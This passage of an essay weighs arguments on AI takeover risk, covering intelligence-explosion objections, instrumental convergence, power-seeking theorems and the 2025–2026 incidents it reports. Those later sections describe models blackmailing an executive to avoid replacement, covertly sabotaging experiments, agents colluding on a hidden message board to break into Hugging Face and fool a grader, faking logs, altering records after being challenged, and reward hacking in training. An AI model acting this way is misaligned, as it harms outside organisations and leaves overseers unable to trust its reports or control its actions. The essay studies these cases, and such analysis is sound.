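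A natural reply is that progress also depends on the amount of research effort. Chips kept improving because effort grew as fast as the problems got harder. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems themselves supply the extra effort, so progress can accelerate even though each discovery is harder than the last. Diminishing returns lower r, but they don't prove that it is below 1. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders of the intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns in their models.

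He also objects that bottlenecks would limit how fast AI could improve. If you can speed up nine-tenths of a process as much as you like but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip factories, power stations and mines take time to build. This is a good argument against unlimited acceleration, but a tenfold speed-up would still fit a decade of AI progress into a year, which is probably faster than most legislatures could cope with.

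Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. This objection is weaker than it looks because chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds. Chalmers concedes that his argument works on some scales of intelligence and fails on others. Thorstad can fairly ask defenders of the argument which scale they mean and why it matters for power in the real world.

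Thorstad's strongest point is that rapid growth may not last. In 1960 a famous model projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The model fitted past data well, but population growth then slowed. Chalmers argues that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design "nothing of importance". Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer.

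Thorstad shows that philosophers haven't established the case for a sustained intelligence explosion. He doesn't claim to have shown that one is impossible, and he argues against an extreme version of the idea. Even a brief burst of growth that made AI ten times as capable might be enough to cause a disaster.

### Kelly's objections

The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Intelligence, he says, is a mixture of many abilities, and nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin and a gorilla on a single scale. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could do, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to produce many strange new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things but none better at everything.

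He may well be right about intelligence, but the argument for an explosion does not require it. Chalmers had already restated the argument using any ability that improves itself, such as programming. If better programmers can write programs that program even better than they do, programming ability could explode. The effect on other abilities depends on how closely they are linked to programming. Chalmers finds a link to scientific ability more plausible than a link to happiness.

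Kelly's objection is therefore more useful as a warning about which abilities would improve rapidly. AI might become extraordinary at writing code and proving theorems while improving much more slowly at diplomacy or military strategy. Such an AI would be less able to take over than the word "superintelligence" suggests, but it might still be very dangerous because much of the world runs on software.

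Kelly also doubts that intelligence can keep rising and asks why humans couldn't already be near the limit. Chalmers answers that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach that limit.

Kelly's best objection is to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Reading everything ever written about cells and thinking hard isn't enough to cure cancer, because a cure also requires experiments, and those have to wait for cells to grow.

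Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, simulated this idea. His artificial agents chose which hypotheses to test, and the more intelligent ones chose better, but every test took the same time regardless of which agent chose it. Even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. This result is partly built into the simulation, since a real superintelligence might also invent quicker tests or run many at once. The simulation does explain why AI research could be an exception to Kelly's rule. Researchers can test much of it on a computer, so slow experiments give the least protection there.

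AI research still takes time. The 2024 essay *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* points out that no single person or machine designs a modern AI system alone. Meta credited 736 people with work on its Llama 3.1 models, up from around 170 for Llama 2, even though it was already using its own models to prepare the training data. The essay predicted that AI might write 80% or more of the code for new models within a few years without any single moment when machines took over.

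### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

Anthropic reached that level in May 2026, when it said Claude had written 80% of the code that went into its products and research. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress, because AI can write a lot of code that matters little.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a more useful measure called the "time horizon". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this figure had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later put the doubling time at roughly four months. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached that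 limit by spring.

We also can't infer r from the trend, because the model holds computing power fixed, while companies were buying far more of it every year. Burtsev (2026) shows mathematically in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* that AI can improve quickly without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before anyone notices an acceleration.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The ratings should be treated with caution because Anthropic used its own models to make them. Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

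Two months later, METR reported on a study that Anthropic had commissioned. According to *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks "at around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". Both this finding and the earlier one could be correct, though they sound quite different. The acceleration may have come late in the period, or progress on well-specified tasks may have been faster than progress overall.

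Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration due to AI. Sceptics quoted in *Iron Makes Iron* say that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. Even if AI caused all of a doubling in speed, it could be a one-off gain.

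There is already some evidence of diminishing returns. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* reports that, in a narrow test, Claude could make AI training code run 3 times faster in mid-2025 and 52 times faster later. METR tried a harder version of the problem. It gave six AI models the March 2026 version of a small training program, which volunteers had already made much faster, and let the models spend up to $10,000 looking for further improvements. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare agents like these to apple-picking robots that might clear the low branches very quickly but still leave the high ones to people.

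### Does the loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to answer this question. In it, nine economists ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or computing power. Their condition for this is the same as r being above 1 in the model.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They assume that a given percentage increase in companies' research effort produces an equal percentage increase in the efficiency of algorithms, because both have roughly tripled every year. Past data suggest that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

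The actual figure seems to be lower than 15%. While the index rose by 16 points from early 2025, Anthropic's engineers went from little measurable benefit to reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a compound gain of about 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Research also speeds up by less than the engineers do, because it needs computers to run experiments.

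However, 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit per point is rising. Suppose the engineers were 1.3 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all sixteen. Each of the last eight points would then have added about 15%, which is right at the threshold. Nobody has published data good enough to rule this out. Two of the economists wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

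Even a self-sustaining loop could stall. If AI improved only some parts of the research, the neglected parts would eventually hold back the rest, and the economists expect "growth spurts" that end this way. The loop might also improve only the abilities useful for AI research.

Looking at one company at a time can also make the loop seem weaker than it is. In Burtsev's model, improvements spread between laboratories. Suppose each unit of progress at either of two companies leads to another 0.7 units there and 0.4 at its rival, through published research or shared tools. Without the other, either company's progress would die out. Together, each unit leads to 1.1 more, so each round of progress is larger than the last. AI might then advance very quickly without any one system pulling far ahead, which would make Bostrom's story less likely even though an intelligence explosion was under way.

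### How much time people would have

Burtsev's model also limits how fast an explosion could go. An improvement can't feed back into research until somebody has built and tested the next system. If each unit of progress leads to 1.2 units in the next generation, the extra gains grow by at most 20% per generation. With six months between generations, they would take almost two years to double. A takeover within days would require generations that last hours, and nothing published about how companies train their largest models suggests that generations that short are close.

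People can also deliberately slow the process. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion was that people, or the machines, would choose not to continue. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In Luuk's simulation, a superintelligent agent working in software finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps needed slow outside approval. Such approval rules have to exist before the acceleration starts, and an AI that could get around them would keep its speed advantage.

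All of this assumes that people know an acceleration has begun. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data on how much of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers. That figure is one of those most needed to tell whether the loop has become self-sustaining.

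## Would a superintelligence want power over people?

An AI far more capable than people would still need a reason to use its abilities against them. Many people doubt that it would have one, because they think animals evolved the desire to dominate through a process that machines never went through.

### Domination as an animal drive

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence alone doesn't produce a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In their view, animals' impulse to dominate comes from a survival instinct that evolution gave them, and AI didn't develop that instinct because it never needed to evolve.

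If they are right, people who fear a takeover are projecting primate vices onto an imagined mind cleverer than their own. Edge's *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* makes the stronger claim that only a fully Darwinian process could give any creature the kind of autonomy people have.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that people who expect AI to seek power confuse two meanings of "goal". He writes that an evolved creature's goals are drives that persist across situations and belong to a self that tries to stay alive, while a programmed goal is a narrow target within a task. A moth's genes spread if the deceptive markings on its wings work, but a language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. Boudry says a language model will stay idle forever if no one asks it anything.

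The charge of projection is fair against a lot of science fiction. But that last picture fits a chatbot better than the AI agents companies now sell, which work for hours without a new instruction. Language models also learn from human writing, so they can pick up human patterns of behaviour without evolving. Boudry explains apparent deception by today's models this way, as continuing a familiar kind of story, and he admits that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. A system that only imitated an ambitious person could do much of the same damage as one with real ambitions.

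### Breeding AI like dogs

Developers do select AI systems. They train many versions, release some and drop the rest, and new versions inherit much from old ones. In Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares this to dog breeding. Breeders killed dogs that attacked people, or stopped them from having puppies, and most breeds are now friendly. Companies likewise hurry to retrain a chatbot that encourages suicide or urges users to leave their spouses. Some models have become so cautious that customers find them boring.

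Breeding never fully removed the wolf's instincts from dogs, and cattle still kick when they are distressed. Boudry wants AI developers to do better than breeders did. His model is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants diners to eat it and recommends the best cuts. He thinks an AI system shouldn't have even a hint of an instinct for self-preservation.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) judge domestication by who controls reproduction. Animals that escape and choose their own mates have gone feral, and house cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems remain domesticated as long as people decide which ones to build, copy and release. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since an army could breed it for lethality just as people have bred fighting dogs.

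Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thinks competition takes these decisions away from the breeders. His 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, their differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and their offspring must inherit those differences. AI systems meet all three conditions. Companies and armies that want to beat their rivals will hand more decisions to the most effective systems, and Hendrycks expects those systems to deceive, seek power and ignore moral constraints when doing so gives them an advantage.

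Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, but dogs meet them too. Blind selection makes creatures selfish because selfish creatures usually leave more offspring. When people do the selecting, as they do when breeding dogs, the result depends on which traits they choose. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish airlines for crashes.

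Aviation is a hopeful but imperfect precedent. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can go wrong in far more ways than a nuclear reactor, and that its developers understand its inner workings less well.

Both sides agree that blind selection would be dangerous, but they disagree about which AI systems get copied and why. Suppose one system in a thousand resists shutdown, and that resisters are therefore copied 5% more than other systems in each generation. They would make up half of all systems after about 142 generations. That would take 71 years if a generation is a new commercial model every six months, but less than six days if it is a program copying itself every hour. If developers also catch and delete a tenth of the resisters in each generation, however, resisters leave only 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many copies as other systems, and they die out.

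To decide between Hendrycks and his critics, we would therefore need to know whether power-seeking systems win more customers or contracts, how often developers catch them, and whether any systems copy themselves without permission. Rana and Singh (2026) ask for this sort of measurement in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They want regulators to have a repeatable way to tell when a system can evolve enough to need special controls.

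### Can the breeders see what they are breeding?

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control the AI's reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection happens in an open environment without human control. They think that current research is moving towards ecosystem scenarios, and that breeder scenarios aren't safe either.

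Farmers select cattle for milk and maize for size, and neither trait affects whether people can control them. AI developers select for intelligence, and human control depends on people being more intelligent than what they control. The NESS (2026) points out that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that programmers have spent decades selecting chess computers for ability, and that these computers are no harder to control now that they beat every grandmaster.

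Testing is another problem. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they will probably miss rare failures. For example, if a model does something disastrous once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing the problem. A billion uses would then produce about a thousand disasters. Boudry replies that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either. That is true, but a dangerous dog that its breeder fails to identify can harm only a limited number of people.

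A system that understood how people were selecting it could also pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich object that only a system that was already selfish would pretend, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This objection works against Hendrycks, whose argument needs evolution to produce the selfishness, but it fails if a system could have a reason to protect itself without being selfish. Boudry and Friederich leave that possibility outside the scope of their paper.

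Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions. Boudry expects feral AI, meaning systems that have escaped human control, to appear eventually through an accident or malice, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He also accepts Müller and colleagues' warning that a partly successful attempt to wipe out such agents would favour the ones best at hiding, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He still doesn't expect them to end the world, because computer viruses and antivirus software have been in an arms race for decades without a catastrophe, and well-behaved AI could help hunt down the feral kind. His argument depends on the defenders keeping up, which they might not do if one system suddenly became far more capable than the rest.

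### A reason without a drive

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's slogan for the other way a machine could come to protect itself: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." If a robot's only goal is to bring you coffee, it can't do that once you switch it off. It therefore has a reason to stop you from doing so, even though it has no fear of death and no ancestors who fought for survival.

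Steve Omohundro made the general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His example was a robot designed only to play chess. He argued that, without careful design, it would resist people who tried to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because more computers and more time would help it play better chess. He called these tendencies "drives", though he meant that they follow from planning and don't have to be built in.

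Nick Bostrom later developed this into the thesis of instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for many different final goals. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's current goals, improving one's own intelligence, better technology and more resources. All five would be useful to an AI system whether its goal is to cure cancer or to count grains of sand. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If both theses are true, you can't conclude from a harmless-sounding goal that a system is harmless.

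Chess computers are evidence for both sides. A chess program guards its queen, although nobody gave it a desire for queens, because a player with a queen has more ways to win. It gains power on the board and takes power from its opponent, even though it did not evolve. Yet it does nothing to avoid being switched off. Boudry and Friederich attribute this to its having no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. It plans only its moves in the game. A superintelligence that ran a company or a research programme would have to plan in the real world, where there are people who can switch it off.

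Boudry finds instrumental convergence weak and speculative because he doesn't think a desire for self-preservation comes with greater ability. He is right that ability alone isn't enough, since a system also has to pursue some goal in the world. But a system with such a goal has a reason to stay switched on, even without a separate desire to preserve itself.

But a means can be useful for nearly every goal and still be the best choice for very few of them. Being head of government, for example, would help with almost anything a citizen might want to achieve, from a new bypass to world peace. Yet hardly anybody runs for the job, because it takes years, most candidates lose, and there are easier ways to achieve goals like a bypass.

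### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They treat the world as a set of states, like squares on a board. An agent moves from state to state, collecting the reward its goal assigns to each. An optimal agent takes the route that earns the most reward.

Suppose an agent has two moves. The first leads to a single end state, A. The second leads to a choice between three others, B, C and D. We know nothing about the agent's goal, so we draw the value of each end state independently from the same distribution. Each of the four is then equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent makes the second move 75% of the time.

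The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because of the 24 ways to assign four different values to the four end states, six put the highest value on A and 18 put it on B, C or D. Turner and colleagues reassign values in the same way to prove results about much more complicated worlds, as long as the options one move leads to include a copy of the options the other leads to. They define the power of a position as, roughly, the best result an agent could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is 0.5 for the move to A and 0.75 for the move to the junction.

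Now suppose A means accepting shutdown and the junction means staying on. An optimal agent with a randomly chosen goal would usually stay on. If staying on let it reach 99 end states instead of three, it would stay on 99% of the time.

The mathematics is correct, but developers don't pick goals at random. If training made shutdown the best outcome for 95% of systems, 95% of optimal agents would accept it, no matter how many alternatives there were. The underlying fear is that training might fail to give a system the goal its developers intended, but a goal that narrowly missed the intended one would still be very different from one chosen at random. A 2022 sequel by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extends the results to many systems that aren't optimal, but it doesn't establish which goals training produces.

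David Thorstad, whose objections to the intelligence explosion appeared earlier, argues in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024) that a proof that power is useful doesn't show that AI systems would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity, which the argument for catastrophe requires. In the example above, "power" means having more options, and there are no people to lose theirs. Someone can keep their options open without taking away anyone else's, for example by saving money and staying on good terms with the neighbours.

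The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's list more directly in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He also imagines an agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which choices rationality alone would favour. He finds that the agent would be biased towards keeping more options open for later, keeping its current desires, and leaving less to chance. He finds no general bias towards the other items on the list, including self-preservation and acquiring resources. He concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe only weakly.

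The bias against chance could make a takeover either more or less likely. Suppose shutdown in the example instead leads to one of three outcomes at random, while staying on still lets the agent choose between three others. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent now prefers to stay on five times in six, up from three in four, because the average of three values is rarely very high, while the best of three often is. A machine could see leaving the future to other people as this sort of lottery. But trying to overthrow them is also a lottery, so the same bias makes the machine less inclined to try unless it is confident of winning.

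So the theorems show that an agent can favour power without having evolved, which counters part of LeCun and Zador's argument. They don't establish how likely a real system is to seek power over people.

### How single-minded would useful systems be?

All these arguments are strongest for something close to a perfect maximiser, and Grace doubts that useful systems have to be like that. She imagines a range of thermostats, from a simple one that turns the heating on and off, to a cleverer one that also opens the windows, to one that pays for research, influences your culture and builds a vast mining empire, all to keep your room at 68 degrees. Few customers would want the last one. She notes that employers, similarly, often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

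Some theorists expect a system to become more single-minded on its own, because inconsistent preferences waste resources and a clever system would want to fix them. Grace isn't sure that these fixes would make its preferences consistent overall. Imagine a system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences will still be circular.

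Grace also points out that only long-term goals give a system much reason to accumulate power. Someone who cares about winning a timed game of chess doesn't stop to earn money for better training. If a system valued results 1% less for each day it had to wait, a result a year away would be worth about 2.6% as much as the same result today, so a takeover that needed years of preparation would rarely be worth the effort.

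*Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* challenges this reassurance by claiming that AI's weakness at long projects and its lack of anything like desire are more or less the same fact. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles, and a system that finishes one has to keep returning to its goal after each obstacle. From the outside, that looks a lot like wanting something. One reply is that a system might be very good at working out which action would best achieve X without wanting X, because it could do the same for Y if asked.

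That reply describes an AI that only gives advice. Companies are also building agents that act on their own answers, and the length of the tasks these agents can finish has grown quickly. If the essay is right, they should also be getting more persistent. But an agent can persist until a project is done and then stop, as a builder can go home after finishing a bridge. Boudry cites Eric Drexler, who points out that a single AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for brief tasks and then stop, with no lasting entity that could hold a grudge or keep a plan.

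Developers therefore have some choice about how single-minded their systems are. Whether they exercise that choice depends on how profitable it is to build agents that pursue one objective for months unsupervised.

### Some resources or all power

Even a system with lasting goals might want only a small part of what people have. A warehouse robot seeks resources in a sense, because it needs electricity, but it doesn't need the whole power grid. Conflict becomes likely when goals have no upper limit. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy filling the world with red cubes, until there wasn't enough energy for all the painting and cutting.

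How much a system wants affects how likely success would have to be before it tried to take over. Suppose a system with a modest goal has a 90% chance of achieving it by ordinary means, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing. It gains from a takeover attempt only if the chance of success is above 90%. A system that wants as much of the universe as it can get, and expects to get a thousandth of it by peaceful trade, would gain from an attempt with any chance of success above 0.1%.

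Modest goals offer less protection than they seem to, though. Bostrom imagines an AI system with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has made a million, so it has a reason to keep building better equipment to count them. A superintelligence might also have a 99% chance of taking over successfully, and then even the system with the modest goal would raise its chance of reaching that goal by 9 percentage points if it tried. If only the risk of failure keeps a system from attempting a takeover, the system becomes less safe as it becomes more capable.

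Even a little concern for people could stop the modest system from taking over. If it counted a takeover as a loss equal to a tenth of its goal's value, a gain of 9 points wouldn't be enough, and it would leave people in charge. The system that wants the universe would gain 989 times as much from a takeover with those odds as it could get peacefully, so only enormous concern for people would stop it. Developers who can't be sure of giving a machine good values can still make their mistakes less dangerous by giving it modest goals.

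## What has the behaviour of AI systems shown so far?

Since 2025, people have been able to check some of these arguments against real systems. Researchers have built artificial situations that give an AI model a reason to act against people, and in 2026 AI agents broke into real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. None of these systems was a superintelligence, but their behaviour can show whether training gives models the goals their developers intended, and what models do when they can't reach a goal by permitted means.

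### Staged tests

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of a fictional company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was about to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. According to the summary in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every developer were willing to do some kind of harm, and in extreme scenarios some took actions that could have led to a person's death.

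This supports the view that a system can act to protect itself without having evolved a fear of death. But the researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Some models also suspected they were being tested. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it wrote that it was in an evaluation. If models behave better when they suspect a test, tests may make them look safer than they are.

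A second study, which OpenAI published with the testing group Apollo Research in September 2025, was about "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to think through a rule against covert actions before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test runs for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. This is good evidence that training can greatly reduce the behaviour. However, the trained models also mentioned more often that someone might be testing them, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks it isn't being tested.

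In a 2026 successor to its blackmail study, Anthropic had models work as research assistants in an AI laboratory, where some of them objected to the experiment they were assigned. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced numbers the experiment depended on with zeros and let the run appear successful. It admitted this only when asked directly. Several other models also interfered without permission but disclosed it. A model whose only goal was to complete its task would have had no reason to sabotage it. This matters for recursive self-improvement because AI systems that help build their successors could sabotage that work too.

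### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can use a particular flaw to break into a program. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts. Two of the researchers work for METR and the third for the safety group Redwood Research.

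One agent, stuck on an impossible task, noticed that it could create folders on a server from which all the agents downloaded software. It put a request for help in a folder's name, and other agents replied in the same way. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret answer to any of their tasks. But they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating, so hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the grader. On 10 July one agent found working login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents joined an attack on the company to search its private files for information about how the grader worked. According to OpenAI, they needed less than 13 hours to get from running code on one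 of Hugging Face's machines to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The agents didn't need to do any of this. OpenAI wasn't using a grader that read transcripts, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the answer it had already calculated.

OpenAI also missed several warnings. Agents had built a similar message board during training in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared server. OpenAI replaced it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board a day later. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. This record is discouraging for anyone who relies on human oversight as the last defence against AI, because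 people saw several of the warnings and misjudged them.

### Were they only chasing a score?

The milder reading is that the agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set up badly. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and many of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

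The agents' reasoning mostly fits this reading. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of the attack. Of these, 97 were interested in the grader, 66 aimed to get access or credentials that might be useful more generally, and 21 aimed to help the other agents. The exact numbers are uncertain because an AI model sorted the motives and the investigators didn't have time to check its work carefully. None of the motives they listed was a wish for power over people.

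But the fact that the agents were only pursuing a score is not very reassuring, since the only goal of Omohundro's chess robot was to win at chess. The agents took over other people's computers because doing so looked useful for passing a test, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. They also recognised that they were breaking the rules. One reasoned that the attack "is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and carried on. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that refused to take part and none that tried to alert a human.

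The agents did respect a few limits. One asked the others for permission to email a researcher and request access to a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

The models' training was also at fault. When OpenAI reviewed it, the company found that it had been rewarding similar behaviour for some time. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software by studying how it responded to inputs. The agent instead broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. Cheating and attempts to break out of the permitted environment became more common as training went on. This is a clear, if modest, example of the unintended goals that Yudkowsky and Soares expect from training. It also gives some reason for hope, because developers can try to fix a cause they have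 found.

### What the agents' cooperation means

LeCun and Dung hope that AI systems would restrain one another. In this case, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing quickly joined it. This was a poor test of their idea, though, because about 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. A world with many different AI systems might go better, but the other 5% of attackers were copies of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

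The message board also weakens Drexler's point that a system made of short-lived models has no lasting entity to keep a plan. The agents wrote their plan down, so it outlived them. The agent that started the board had a limited budget. When a newcomer arrived with the same task and far more time, the first agent handed over its notes, and the newcomer later directed hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different model found a stolen signing key that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to make themselves administrators again.

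However, the agents showed little sign of wanting to survive. Many volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and some crashed their own runs to learn something that would help the others. This counts against the idea that capable systems will put their own survival first. But it offers little reassurance, because a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for it can take risks that a cautious agent wouldn't.

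The agents also learned to fake the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain faked entries, all of them small and obvious tests as far as the investigators could tell. The agents were trying to deceive the automated grader and rarely seemed to consider deceiving people, but a falsified log could mislead anyone who relies on it. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. Since that model had taken part in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

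### Other incidents in 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

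The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

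Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. That view is reasonable for most of the incidents, since the models had instructions to attack something and false information about where they were. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had recognised that the information was false. The newest model's restraint is encouraging, but it was observed in only one run, and Anthropic warns against concluding much from it.

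In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, saw an Anthropic model contact real people and try to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code, KRDO reported. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had vetoed doing this. After someone challenged the model's actions, it altered earlier records and considered continuing under a new identity. Anthropic replied that the institute had tested its models under "deliberately permissive conditions", without safeguards or specific limits on how they used the internet. These conditions help to explain the attack, but they don't really explain why the model altered the records.

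Other cases became public in the autumn. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police and submitted a federal form after being told not to. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* adds that in May, after a similar configuration mistake, a Gemini model guessed passwords and used exposed credentials to break into three companies.

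In October a company called Trajectory Labs asked agents for the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and told them repeatedly never to give up. About 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research group whose benchmark supposedly contained the problems. According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, Epoch recorded 36,411 requests to a test page in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs said the agents were running Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which Epoch could not confirm. As with ExploitGym, an impossible task led to the agents' behaviour. But people often give their employees impossible tasks by mistake, and they will do the same with AI agents.

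### How common is this behaviour?

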